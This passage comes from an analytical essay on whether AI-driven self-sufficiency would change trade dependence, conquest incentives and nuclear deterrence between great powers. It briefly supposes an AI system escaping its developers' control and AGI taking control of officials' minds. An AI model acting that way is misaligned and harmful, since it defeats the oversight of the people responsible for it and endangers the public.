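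The United States has a similar problem with rare earths, which go into the strongest magnets. Späth puts China's share of refining at about 90 per cent, so ore from other countries mostly goes through Chinese plants too. He also puts its share of deposits at about 70 per cent, but that is closer to its share of mining, and it holds only about half of known reserves. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks some foreign carmakers had to pause production for lack of magnets. It announced wider controls that October but suspended them for a year in November as part of a trade truce. A robot needs a magnet in nearly every joint, so a country automating its economy would at first depend more on these metals.

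Späth considers the dependence asymmetric because American control over ASML's exports relies on Dutch cooperation, whereas China needs no other government's consent to withhold rare earths. This favours China in the short run, but over several years the United States may have the advantage. Refining rare earths is dirty and China does it cheaply, but the chemistry is well known, and the United States led rare-earth production until the 1980s. A state willing to pay could probably build refineries within a few years, while ASML took about two decades to turn extreme ultraviolet lithography into a commercial product. The advantage would move back towards China if its prototype allowed it to do the same in much less time.

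Neither side has to be self-sufficient to withstand a cutoff for a while. If a country uses 100 tonnes of a metal a year and needs four years to open its own refinery, a stockpile of 400 tonnes would cover the gap. Stockpiling works less well for chips, because they improve so fast. A state cut off from new chips could keep using its old ones, but if its rival's computing power doubled every year, the rival would have eight times its original amount after three years. The balance of power would shift heavily toward the rival, even if the first state's domestic output didn't fall.

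### Sudden and gradual decoupling

Governments can cut trade all at once or over many years, and the economic damage is likely to differ greatly. In his Forethought essay, Davidson compares the two for a United States that already produces more than half of world output. Under sudden decoupling, it stops trading with everyone else, and output falls everywhere until countries learn to make what they used to import. Under gradual decoupling, it replaces imports step by step, so its output keeps rising but more slowly than it otherwise would. Davidson finds the gradual path especially plausible.

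For the sudden case, Davidson assumes in a thought experiment that every country's output briefly falls to a third of its previous level. He gives no estimate to support this figure. The fall is far larger than Ossa's 12 per cent loss for the United States, but Ossa compares economies that have finished adjusting, while Davidson imagines one that has just lost supplies it does not yet know how to make. Because output falls by the same proportion everywhere, each country's share of world output stays the same.

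Assuming equal proportional losses helps the argument, but the assumption isn't obviously true. If the United States produces 60 and everyone else 40, and both fall to a third, the shares stay at 60 and 40 per cent. If American output falls to a third but everyone else's only halves, each side produces 20 and the United States loses its majority. The rest of the world would have ASML, TSMC and most of the world's factories, and its members could keep trading with one another. But it would lose access to American AI, which could hurt it more than losing any component. The side that could replace its missing inputs sooner would gain relative to the other.

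Davidson argues that even a large loss might be worth accepting because an AI-driven economy could recover quickly. An economy whose output has fallen to a third of its former level has to double about 1.6 times to recover. That takes 37 years at 3 per cent growth, about 19 months if output doubles every year, and 11 days if it doubles every week.

These times assume that the break does not slow growth itself, but in Davidson's equation for hyperbolic growth, it would. With the numbers used earlier for the leader, output of 60 grows at 6 per cent a year. If output fell to 20, growth would drop to 2 per cent, and the economy would need about 33 years to get back to 60. Rebuilding a known industry is usually faster than developing it the first time, so the true delay would probably be shorter. Ossa's loss of 12 per cent would set the same economy back by a little over two years. A government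 choosing between sudden and gradual decoupling would probably learn which of these cases it was in only after the break.

Germany's loss of Russian gas shows how an economy can adjust when one import is suddenly cut off. Russia supplied about half of Germany's imported gas before 2022 and stopped its pipeline deliveries that summer. German output shrank by less than 1 per cent the following year, although some industrialists had predicted disaster. Households and factories used less gas, and Norway and sellers of liquefied gas supplied more. The case is weak evidence about doing without foreign trade, because Germany could still buy gas from other suppliers.

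Most governments want something short of autarky. Campanella defines self-reliance as building domestic capacity. He distinguishes it from protectionism, which aims to hurt a trading partner, and from autarky, because a state can limit self-reliance to a few critical industries. He argues that no country has the resources to insulate even these industries completely, so self-reliance is more likely to produce regional blocs. AI could weaken his argument where a country lacks skilled labour, but not where it lacks ore.

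Self-sufficiency would also be much easier for a bloc than for a single state. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Australia together have nearly everything needed to make advanced chips, as well as large mineral reserves, though they would have to expand refining. China and Russia together have plenty of energy and factories but lack the best chips. A bloc could not be self-sufficient if a crucial member stayed out, and Taiwan's factories would be in danger from the first day of a war.

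### Would AI increase trade first?

AI could raise the value of trade before lowering it, because American AI would be worth most when combined with factories and workers abroad. Davidson thinks the split of the gains would depend on competition among American AI companies. A single company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains, but if several competed, a German factory owner might keep the larger part.

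A simple formula with invented quantities shows how large the gain from trade could be. Suppose output is the square root of the product of cognitive work and physical capacity. The United States has 90 units of cognitive work and 20 of physical capacity, and everyone else has 10 and 80. If they work separately, the United States produces about 42.4 and the others about 28.3, or 70.7 in total. If they combine their resources, they produce 100, about 41 per cent more. Some gain will exist as long as one side has more cognitive work relative to its physical capacity than the other.

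Some trade would shrink from the start. India's exports of services, including much software and office work, are worth roughly a tenth of its output. An American firm that can run an AI programmer at home has less need to hire a company in Bangalore. Indian firms might use AI to sell more complicated services, but those sales would no longer depend on having skilled workers who earn less than Americans. India could lose important export income before it had built the factories or data centres to replace it.

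Both sides could also use the gains from combining AI with foreign factories to depend less on each other. American firms could spend their profits on robots and factories at home, and other countries could spend theirs on chips and data centres. If the United States reached 60 units each of cognitive work and physical capacity, and everyone else reached 40 of each, the two sides would produce 60 and 40 separately. Combining them would still give 100, so neither side would gain from trading one for the other.

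## Would states that trade less fight more?

Two countries that had each built up their own AI and factories might gain little from trading with each other, and liberal thinkers have long argued that countries with less to gain from trade are more likely to fight. Montesquieu wrote in the eighteenth century that trade leads to peace because it makes nations depend on one another. War interrupts trade, so a government that attacks a trading partner loses its gains from trade and also has to pay for the fighting.

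Suppose a state expects to gain 3 per cent of its income by seizing a disputed province and to lose 2 per cent in the fighting. An attack would leave it worse off if it also lost trade worth 4 per cent of its income, but slightly better off if that trade were worth only half a per cent.

*AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post that its author calls fairly speculative, argues that states keep to common rules because the rules protect trade that benefits all of them. If AGI made one country overwhelmingly productive, other countries would lose their comparative advantages, and that country would have less reason to keep to the rules.

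A productivity lead does not by itself destroy comparative advantage, but a version of the post's conclusion still holds. As the example of chips and cloth showed, trade can become almost worthless to the leader while staying valuable to its partner. The leader would then lose most of its commercial reason for restraint, while its partner would have as much reason as before. The partner would probably give in to demands rather than fight, so the result might be extortion more often than war.

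The post also contrasts "maritime" states, which depend on trade, with "continental" ones, which rely on their own land and resources. The historian Sarah Paine has popularised this distinction. Her essay *By Land or by Sea* (2025) describes maritime states whose navies and coast guards work together to protect trade from piracy. She counts the United States among them and thinks China, Russia, Iran and North Korea want to undermine the order that maritime states maintain. The United States might start to behave like a continental power and stop defending that order if AGI made it self-sufficient.

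Quiggin (2024) had already objected to Paine's distinction in *The end of maritime power*, arguing that the era of maritime dominance is over, mainly because ships are an old technology. Trade dependence is also a poor guide to which states are maritime and which are continental in Paine's sense. China's imports are a larger share of its output than America's, and China builds more merchant ships than any other country. Britain, the model maritime power, fought China in 1839–42 partly to force it to trade. How much a state trades is at most one influence on its strategy, so a United States that traded less would not necessarily become a continental power.

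### Waltz's opposite view

Waltz argued in 1970 that interdependence was low and probably falling, that it had been higher in Europe before the First World War, and that peace did not require it. In *Theory of International Politics*, he noted that exports and imports together equaled between a third and a half of national output in the main European powers just before they went to war in 1914. In the 1970s they equaled roughly a tenth in the United States and the Soviet Union, which had not gone to war with each other.

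He reasoned that close contact creates occasions for conflict. States that trade heavily with each other quarrel over tariffs, debts and the treatment of their citizens, and a state that depends on foreign supplies will want to control their sources. A large state that produces most of what it needs can ignore much of what happens elsewhere. On this view, AI would make great powers safer by giving them less to quarrel about.

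The comparison is weak evidence, since the superpowers also had nuclear weapons. Self-sufficient states have not always stayed out of other regions. The United States has exported more petroleum than it imports since 2020, yet it bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 because it was worried about a weapon, not its fuel supply. States also fight over territory and rank, and AI would not make these more plentiful. China, for example, claimed Taiwan for decades before the island made advanced chips.

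### What the statistics show

John Oneal and Bruce Russett published the best-known evidence for the commercial peace in a series of late-1990s studies. They compared pairs of states year by year, eventually from 1885 to 1992, to see which had militarised disputes (threats, displays or uses of force). They measured trade between the two states as a share of each one's output and used the lower figure, because the less dependent state is freer to use force. After they allowed for distance, alliances, relative power and democracy, pairs with high trade had a yearly risk of dispute between a third and a half lower than average pairs.

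Katherine Barbieri reached a partly opposite result in 1996. In her data on Europe from 1870 to 1938, low to moderate interdependence went with fewer conflicts, but high interdependence went with more. One reason for the disagreement is that she measured each partner's share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett measured trade with the partner as a share of the country's output. Suppose one country's trade equals 4 per cent of its output, half of it with one neighbour, and a second country's trade equals 60 per cent of output, a tenth of it with the same neighbour. The first country depends more on the neighbour by Barbieri's measure, but the second depends on it three times as much by Oneal and Russett's, because that trade is worth 6 per cent of its output rather than 2. A largely self-sufficient state that still bought one vital input from one supplier would resemble the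 first country.

Another problem, which Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) identify in *Make Trade Not War?*, is that Barbieri did not control for distance. Neighbours trade more and fight more than distant states do, so leaving out distance can make trade look like a cause of conflict.

Earlier periods may also differ because governments used trade differently. *Militarism and globalization* contrasts the state-directed, imperial trade of the mercantilist era with the more liberal trade that came later. It also cites studies that found exclusive trading networks worsened rivalry between major powers. Export controls on chips and rare earths have moved trade between the United States and China somewhat closer to the older pattern.

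Erik Gartzke argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that open capital markets and economic development matter more than trade. In his data on pairs of states from 1950 to 1992, they accounted for the peace that others had attributed to democracy. Part of his explanation is that open markets let governments show how serious they are. If a leader makes a threat and investors pull out their money, the other side has reason to believe the threat without a war, because the leader accepted an economic loss to make it. Gartzke had earlier estimated that economic freedom was about fifty times as effective as democracy at reducing conflict. The ratio is high partly because the estimated effect of democracy was close to zero, so it is a poor measure of the effect of economic freedom.

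### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues distinguished trade between two states from those states' trade with the rest of the world. If a country imports only from its neighbour, a war with that neighbour stops all its imports. If it buys the same goods in equal amounts from ten countries, including that neighbour, the war stops a tenth of them, and it can replace much of that from the other nine. Trade between two states therefore increases the economic loss they would suffer from a war with each other, while their trade with other countries reduces it.

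To test this, they used almost 224,000 yearly observations of pairs of states between 1950 and 2000. They counted displays and uses of force as well as wars. They then used their estimates to calculate how the average risk in 2000 would have changed if trade had gone back to its 1970 level.

| Trade of states less than 1,000 km apart | Yearly risk of conflict |
|---|---|
| As it was in 2000 | 4.46% |
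| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with everyone else at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Thirty years of globalisation had therefore raised the risk for these neighbours by about a fifth. Taken at face value, the last row implies that a general decline in trade would make neighbouring states somewhat safer, the opposite of the Forum post's prediction. But the estimates cannot be extended to complete self-sufficiency. A state that imports nothing has no trade to lose by fighting its neighbour, so trade no longer restrains it.

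The evidence is stronger for the newer claim, that two states' trade with everyone else makes war between them more likely, than for the older claim, that their trade with each other restrains them. The first effect appears in almost every version of the analysis. The second is only marginally significant in the main version, and it disappears when the same pair of states is compared at different times. The researchers plausibly attribute this to poor trade data for countries in conflict.

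### Does war prevent trade?

States usually trade less when they expect to fight each other, and they trade less after they have fought. Martin and colleagues found that a military conflict cut trade between the two sides by more than 35 per cent, and that trade took about 17 years to return to normal. In some versions of the analysis, trade was already falling in the three years before the conflict. Enemies would therefore trade less than friends even if trade had no influence on war.

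Martin and colleagues reduced this problem by using trade figures from four years earlier to predict conflict. They also looked for changes in trade that were unrelated to disputes between the two states. For example, Europe's lower tariffs for poor countries increased those countries' trade with the world, but had no obvious connection to their disputes with one another. This is the study's most convincing test of causation, but the researchers had to leave out the countries that granted such tariffs, including the United States, Japan and the members of the EU.

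Researchers still disagree about whether trade reduces conflict. In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny jointly estimated the effects of trade and conflict on each other and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in 2010 that trade did reduce conflict once the analysis properly accounted for the size of the two states and the distance between them.

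Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, found that for states within 1,000 km of each other between 1950 and 2000, a typical step up in trade between two states reduced their odds of being at war almost to zero. That drop is too large to believe as an effect of trade alone. When they counted only the first year of each war, so that trade lost during the fighting mattered less, the estimate shrank by two-thirds. It also stopped being statistically significant once they accounted for observations of the same pair not being independent.

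### Expected trade

Copeland, whose argument about declining powers came up earlier, thinks a government deciding whether to fight cares about the trade it expects in future, which both sides of this debate overlook. Dependence on trade makes peace attractive if the government expects that trade to continue, as liberals say. But if it expects a cutoff, the same dependence makes it vulnerable, and it may fight to secure what it needs.

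Suppose a state gains 10 from trade but would lose 15 if its partner cut it off, because it has closed the industries that made the traded goods at home. If it thinks trade has a 90 per cent chance of continuing, peace is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15, or 7.5. If it thinks the chance is only 30 per cent, peace is worth −7.5. A war that it values at −2 looks better than peace only in the second case, although the amount of trade today is the same in both.

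The theory explains how high trade could precede both peace and war, but it can become too flexible. Leaders express many hopes and fears, and a historian who knows that a war followed can usually find the fears. A fair test needs evidence of what leaders expected at the time and some reason to think those expectations influenced their decisions.

#### 1914

The First World War is the standard objection to the theory that trade promotes peace, since Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913. Copeland argues that German leaders expected other empires to close their markets and restrict access to raw materials. They had some basis for this, because Joseph Chamberlain had campaigned for a tariff wall around the British Empire and Germany's trade treaty with Russia was due to expire in 1917.

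But British voters had rejected Chamberlain's programme in 1906, and Germany's exports were still growing quickly. The industrialist Hugo Stinnes predicted in 1911 that a few more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe. German generals worried far more about the growth of the Russian army than about trade, so pessimism about trade seems to have been at most a secondary cause of the war.

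The war also began in the part of Europe where trade ties were weakest. Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu pointed out in 2012 that the strongly interdependent powers of western Europe had settled their earlier crises, and that the crisis of 1914 started among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia. Serbia had once sent over four-fifths of its exports to Austria-Hungary. After Austria closed its border to Serbian livestock in 1906 to put pressure on Serbia, Serbia found other customers and Austria's share fell to about a third. This fits the finding of Martin and colleagues, since both sides then had less trade to lose by fighting each other. Interdependence may have made war between Britain and Germany less attractive, but alliances brought both into a quarrel that began elsewhere.

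#### Germany and Japan in the 1930s

Trade collapsed in the Depression, and Germany and Japan both set out to become self-sufficient. Germans remembered the British blockade of 1914–19, which had contributed to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths. In November 1937 Hitler told his military chiefs that Germany could not feed itself from its own land, and could not rely on trade because Britain controlled the sea routes. He concluded that Germany had to take more land. His racial ideology would probably have led him to expand anyway, but fear of losing imports shaped his timing and choice of targets.

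Japan is a clearer case. It seized Manchuria in 1931 partly to build an economic bloc that foreigners could not cut off, and invaded the rest of China in 1937. The war in China used so much fuel and metal that Japan became more dependent on imports, and by 1941 about 80 per cent of its oil came from the United States. That July, Japan occupied southern Indochina, and Washington froze its assets and in effect stopped the oil. Japan had stocks for roughly two years. Before they ran out, its leaders could either withdraw from China or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. They chose to seize the oilfields and went to war in December.

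Neither state was self-sufficient, so these cases do not prove that self-sufficient states are aggressive, though people sometimes cite them as proof. Both expanded because they wanted to be self-sufficient and could not manage it within their own borders. Japan had been nearly self-sufficient from the 1630s to the 1850s, when it admitted very little foreign trade, and it fought no major foreign war in that time. This shows that self-sufficiency need not lead to conquest, but not that it brings peace, since distance and the government's preoccupation with order at home also help to explain why Japan stayed out of wars.

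In the 1930s, the danger arose when a state depended on something vital and expected to lose access to it. AI would reduce that danger wherever machines could make the missing good at home, as Germany made a large part of its wartime fuel from coal. The danger would remain for a state that could automate almost everything but still needed foreign chips or magnets, especially if it needed them to keep up with its rival.

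As long as China cannot make the best chips itself, it has a reason to want control of Taiwan's chip factories, but also a reason to avoid a war that might destroy them. American export controls weaken the reason to avoid war, because China has less to lose if the factories are already barred from selling it their best chips. If China learned to make equally good chips, both reasons would fade, and its decision about war would depend on its political claim to the island and the military risks. New TSMC factories in Arizona likewise make Taiwan's independence less important to the American economy.

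### Alliances without trade

With more than two states, trade can also affect who defends whom. Jackson and Nei modelled this with a network of alliances, where an alliance is any tie that lets two countries coordinate their forces. A country can attack together with any of its allies, and the target's allies defend it unless they have joined the attack. The attackers win if their combined strength is more than γ times that of the defenders, so a γ above 1 means defence has the advantage.

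They call a network of alliances war-stable if it meets three conditions. No country could be successfully attacked. No two countries could form a new alliance that would let them defeat another country. And no country could drop an alliance and stay safe, because maintaining an alliance takes resources and a country would drop one it didn't need.

Suppose countries A, B, C, D and E stand in a ring, each allied with its two neighbours. If C and E form an alliance, C can bring B, D and E into an attack on A, which has nobody left to help it. The network is unstable if A cannot resist all four. It is also unstable if A can, because A never needed its allies and will drop them. Jackson and Nei prove that the same dilemma arises in every network of three or more countries with any alliances, however strong the countries are.

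Trade changes this because countries keep useful trading partners even when they don't need them for defence. Each country then has more defenders, and its partners would lose its trade by attacking it. Suppose all countries are equally strong, each does best with d trading partners, and the spoils of conquest are too small to make attacking a partner worthwhile. The network is then stable if γ is at least (d + 1)/(d − 1). With two partners each, defence must be at least three times as effective as attack, but with ten it only has to be about 22 per cent more effective.

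The historical figures fit the model in outline. The disputes in the last row include threats and uses of force short of war.

| Yearly average | 1820–1959 | 1960–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars per pair of countries | 0.00056 | 0.00005 |
| Wars per country | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Disputes per pair of countries | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Wars per country fell by two-thirds. Wars per pair of countries fell by more than 90 per cent, but that figure overstates the change because the number of pairs grew from about 2,800 to about 18,300 as the number of countries rose from 75 in 1950 to 192 in 2003. Many of the new pairs were small countries on different continents that would never have fought. The average country had about 2.5 alliances between 1816 and 1950 and 10.5 afterwards, and the chance that an alliance would still exist five years later rose from 70 to 95 per cent.

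The volume of trade does not match the decline in war very well. World exports fell from 11.9 per cent of output in 1913 to 7.1 per cent in 1950 and did not return to the 1913 level until the 1970s, by which time wars had already become much rarer. Pacific Standard's *War and Peace … and International Trade* reports that the number of trading partners fits better. The average country had about three in 1870 and eventually had between 17 and 34, depending on the definition. If the number of partners is what matters, a state that cut its total imports but kept buying a little from many countries might preserve much of the benefit. Each tie would still have to be worth more than it cost to maintain.

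The model also allows one kind of peace without trade. A world with no alliances is stable if even the weakest country can resist the two strongest together. Jackson and Nei accept that nuclear weapons in every country could produce this outcome. They reject it as an explanation of the period since 1950, because most countries have no nuclear weapons and alliances have become denser. That is a good argument against nuclear weapons as a general explanation of peace. But if every great power can retaliate with nuclear weapons against any attacker, the great powers meet the condition, and peace among them would not depend on trade. The countries between them would still need protectors.

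### Reasons to cooperate without trade

Rapid growth would give states a reason to avoid war. If a war halts growth for two years in an economy that would otherwise have grown at 3 per cent a year, output ends up about 6 per cent lower than it would have been. At 30 per cent a year, the loss is about 41 per cent. This reason applies as much to a self-sufficient state as to a trading one, but it is weaker for a state that expects its rival to gain even more from two years of peace.

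Some dangers threaten rivals whether or not they trade. The Soviet Union supplied over a billion doses of vaccine to the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and an American doctor led the campaign. A new pandemic or an AI system that escaped its developers' control would give automated states a similar reason to work together. But such cooperation tends to be narrow. The smallpox campaign coincided with the Vietnam War, in which the two superpowers armed opposite sides.

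Two countries can use the same idea at once, which they can't do with most goods, so even identical economies gain by exchanging ideas. States would probably share medical research more readily than advances in AI or robotics, which they could also use to build weapons.

Identical economies can also gain by investing in each other. If their incomes vary independently and by the same amount, and each owns half of the other's assets, each one's income fluctuates about 30 per cent less. Such investments also give each side something to lose, but governments do not always weigh that loss heavily. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 while holding around $300 billion of its reserves in countries that then froze them. After seeing that, a government preparing for a conflict will probably bring its money home first.

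Gartzke's signalling mechanism depends on private investors who can move their money. In an automated economy, most income would go to the owners of machines, so capital flight could hurt a government more than it does now. But investors cannot move data centres and robot factories abroad, and if the state or a few companies close to it owned them, a rival might see little capital flight.

Migration would probably tie countries together less. A country with abundant machine labour gains less from foreign workers, although students, scientists and families would still have reasons to move. Such ties can make a war unpopular, but they do little to protect a government from its rival. In 1942 the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them US citizens.

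### Which findings apply to an automated economy?

The argument that war is less attractive when it destroys something valuable would apply to any economy. But the measured effects of trade would be harder to apply to large powers, because they come mostly from small and medium-sized neighbours without nuclear weapons. Martin and colleagues also found that the effects became extremely small for countries more than 2,000 km apart, and Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 km apart. China and India do share a border, where soldiers on both sides died in a clash in 2020, and trade between them later reached a record. But both countries had strong military reasons to limit the fighting, so this case doesn't show how much trade contributed to their restraint.

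Ending trade would also do little to change what a nuclear-armed state expects to lose in an all-out war. Most estimates put the American loss from ending all foreign trade at between 1 and 12 per cent of income, while a nuclear war could destroy most American cities. Trade could matter more in a lesser confrontation, such as a blockade or a clash between ships, where leaders think escalation unlikely and lost business is one of the main harms they expect.

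Copeland's theory probably applies best to the transition, because it concerns states that still depend on one another and are unsure how long that will last. A promise to keep selling a vital input would reduce the danger only if the buyer believed it. Gradual decoupling gives the buyer time to find substitutes, but also reason to fear a cutoff. Once both states were self-sufficient, neither could threaten the other with a cutoff, and this particular motive for war would disappear.

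Weaker states have more to fear from the loss of trade than great powers do. *AGI and war* points out that people are now the most valuable part of an economy, so an attacker that destroys a population also destroys most of what it could gain by trading with it. If machines did the work, a weak country's people would no longer give it this protection. Forethought advises middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI develops, and to make sure that a future superintelligence would refuse to help the United States or China crush them. They would have to secure that refusal early, while those two countries still needed something from them.

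## Could a stronger state gain by conquering a weaker one?

A state that no longer needed its neighbours as customers or suppliers might still want what they own. Taking it by force would leave the conqueror better off only if it could use enough of the captured wealth to make up for what it spent and lost in the war. Against some countries, it would risk losing its own cities.

### What occupiers have extracted

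Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) found that ruthless occupiers could suppress resistance in industrial countries and make the population work for them, while occupiers who held back from coercion met mass opposition. He studied five occupations, including those by Germany in western Europe, Japan in East Asia and the Soviet Union in eastern Europe. By the late twentieth century, many scholars had assumed that conquering an industrial country was no longer profitable, because nationalist populations would strike, sabotage and rebel until the country cost more to hold than it yielded. Liberman estimated that an unwilling subject country was worth about half as much economically as a committed ally, according to Alex Danchev's review in Times Higher Education, *Vassals can be good for you* (1996).

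Germany extracted a great deal from occupied France. White, in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, puts French occupation payments at over a quarter of GDP a year. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* gives the initial rate as 400 million francs a day, more than the German authorities could spend. Germany also took 92 per cent of France's oil and conscripted 649,000 civilians to work in German factories.

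The economic historian Alan Milward estimated that Germany's wartime revenue from the occupied countries equalled 40 per cent of what it raised from its own taxes, and that 42 per cent of this revenue came from France. German taxes took roughly a quarter to a third of national output, so the occupied countries added the equivalent of about 10 to 13 per cent of German output. *The contribution of Occupied Europe to the German wartime economy* (2019), a blog post, gives a similar range of 10 to 15 per cent for any one year.

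Liberman excluded the cost of conquering the countries and of fighting the enemies that the conquest created from these figures, because he wanted to know whether an occupied economy yields a surplus. He accepted that most attempts at expansion lose money when other states respond, as Britain did when Germany invaded Belgium in 1914.

*The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks, 1999) argues that studies of actual occupations probably overstate how profitable conquest would be elsewhere, because countries that are easy to conquer may also be easy to occupy. Germany extracted a lot from France, but might have had much more trouble doing the same in Britain, which it failed to invade.

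The Soviet Union also seems to have lost money on eastern Europe. It removed large amounts of machinery and goods from East Germany after 1945, but later had to subsidise its allies. Brooks cites an estimate that the Soviet empire cost up to 3 per cent of Soviet output in 1980, and that nearly two-thirds of this went to eastern Europe. Soviet control of eastern Europe was Liberman's only case that began after the Second World War, which matters because Brooks thought advanced economies had changed since then.

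### What a conqueror could not seize

Brooks argued that in the most advanced economies, much of the wealth is in people's skills, and the people with the most valuable skills are often the best able to leave. He conceded that a conqueror could stop most of them by closing the borders quickly. But the conqueror still could not take the wealth home the way earlier conquerors took grain and machinery, because modern machines are worth much less without the workers who know how to run them.

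A conquered economy would also stop improving. New products need investors willing to take risks, and investors would expect a foreign occupier, unrestrained by local courts or elections, to confiscate their profits. Companies had been giving their staff more freedom so they would come up with new ideas, and an occupier would need to watch those people closely. The loss might be small in the first year, but it would accumulate.

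Production had also spread across borders. In the 1990s, Nike ran its management and research from Oregon and made all its products abroad, so an army that captured Oregon would have gained the offices but not the factories. Brooks thought that these factors together had greatly reduced the gains from conquering the most advanced countries, though he considered none of them decisive by itself. They did not apply to a country whose wealth was mostly oil, such as Kuwait, which Iraq invaded in 1990.

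### If machines do the work

AI could make advanced countries more like Kuwait in this respect, because people would no longer be the most valuable part of their economies. If people's share of output fell from 60 per cent to 5, a conqueror that drove them all away would lose very little output. The remaining wealth would be in land, minerals, power stations and factories. The conqueror could run these with its own AI systems, so it would not depend on workers who could emigrate or go on strike.

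Markowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Productive Pacifists*, present statistical evidence that states living mainly on income from land have more reason to conquer territory than states living on production, whether they are democracies or autocracies. They think large conquests have become rarer partly because fewer states now depend mainly on income from land. If AI made labour cheap and natural resources relatively expensive, technologically advanced states might come to depend on it again. This is an extrapolation, because the data come from economies in which people did the work.

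AI could also make an occupation less expensive. Controlling a population has always taken many soldiers, but a few could watch it with cameras, drones and software. Stephen Van Evera argued around 1990 that an occupier would have to ban computers and photocopiers to keep control, which would ruin a modern economy. Liberman answered that the same technology helps the police, and AI surveillance strengthens his argument.

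But even a robot garrison has an opportunity cost, because the robots could be doing other work. *Crude Calculations* (Coe and Markowitz, 2021) attributes the decline of conquest partly to this opportunity cost, which rises with a state's productivity. A robot that spends a year guarding a foreign mine might instead have helped build several more robots at home.

### Sabotage, purchase and growth

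The most advanced machines would be the easiest for a defender to destroy. The owners of a data centre could delete their AI models and wreck the chips before an invading army arrived, and ASML can reportedly disable its best chipmaking machines remotely. The conqueror might already have better models of its own, so losing the chips would matter more to it. Even an undamaged chip factory might soon stop working if it depended on spare parts and software from countries that opposed the invasion.

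Sabotage does less lasting damage to natural resources. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, and crews had put out the last fires by November. Dutch and British engineers wrecked many of the oil installations in the East Indies before Japan captured them in 1942, but by 1943 output was back to about three-quarters of its pre-war level. Japan then had trouble getting the oil home because American submarines sank its tankers. A future conqueror could therefore expect to get the minerals eventually, but it would also have to protect the shipments.

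Buying a weaker state's resources would usually be cheaper than conquering it to get them. If a mine sells $10 billion of metal a year and spends $6 billion producing it, a state that seizes the mine instead of buying the metal saves only $4 billion a year, and it must pay for the war and the garrison out of that. The American war in Iraq cost over $800 billion in direct spending between 2003 and 2011, while Iraq earned roughly $350 billion from oil exports over most of that period. The United States did not fight to confiscate the oil, but it would have made a large loss even if it had taken all of it. *Europe Under Occupation* notes that Germany got more farm produce and other goods from the Soviet Union by buying them before 1941 than by occupying the country afterwards.

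Buying works only if the owner will sell. A state that expects a rival to cut off its supply has a reason to seize a mine even at a loss. The price could also rise far above the cost of production if automated economies competed for the same few deposits. If the metal in the example sold for $50 billion a year and still cost $6 billion to produce, seizing the mine would save eleven times as much as it would at the original price.

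Rapid growth makes conquest less attractive while it lasts. A state that captured an economy a third of its own size, undamaged, would gain as much output as it would from nearly ten years of growth at 3 per cent. If its output doubled every year, the same gain would take five months, probably less time than it would need to fight the war and repair the damage. Once land, energy or materials limited growth, however, a state could expand much further only by taking them from someone else, unless it could reach resources in space. Territory could therefore matter much more in the long run than during the transition.

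### Why a richer state still could not disarm a nuclear one

A nuclear-armed country is more dangerous to conquer, because it may be able to destroy the attacker's cities even after losing the war on the ground. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon sets out the case that AGI would not change this. His example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before it had nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun it unless another great power protected it. Its nuclear forces now make an invasion too dangerous, and the United States has not forced it to give them up, despite leading in tanks, soldiers and warheads.

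AGI could remove this protection only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all the weaker state's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against any that survived. Fearon thinks both unlikely. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment, using thousands of sensors, missiles and other parts that had never worked together in a real attack. Nobody can rehearse such a strike against the actual enemy. AGI could simulate it, but would have no good way to check whether the simulation's assumptions were right.

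The chance of complete success falls quickly as the number of weapons rises. Suppose a state has 200 separately based weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 200 only about 13 per cent of the time. With a 99.9 per cent chance against each weapon, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time, which still leaves nearly one chance in five of retaliation. Real failures would not be independent, because a single error in the attacker's software could leave dozens of weapons intact.

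A defender without AGI can also make its launchers harder to find. It can surround them with decoys that look the same to radar and cameras. It can also choose where to move them by tossing a coin, and no amount of intelligence could predict the result without physical information the attacker lacks. Fearon cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining data from many sensors to find the real targets may be impossible for any computer if the defender uses enough deception.

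A cyberattack to disable the weapons or the system that controls them may not avoid these difficulties. The defender can disconnect that system from outside networks and authenticate orders with printed tables of random codes. A break in communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored contact with them.

A perfect missile defence would face similar problems. The weaker state could add decoys, build missiles that change course in flight, or place warheads in orbit and bring them down on an unpredictable path. Fearon suggests that it could also attack without missiles, by smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, as traffickers do with drugs, or releasing them from underwater drones near ports. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about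 American missile defences.

He admits one exception. If AGI could take control of the minds of a country's leaders or officers, he does not know what could be done about it, though he adds that nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser worries. He also sets aside capabilities limited only by the laws of physics, since a policy debate cannot make progress if every countermeasure can be defeated by an imagined capability. That is reasonable for planning, but it makes his argument less informative about kinds of superintelligence that people cannot yet analyse.

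### Could AI find the submarines?

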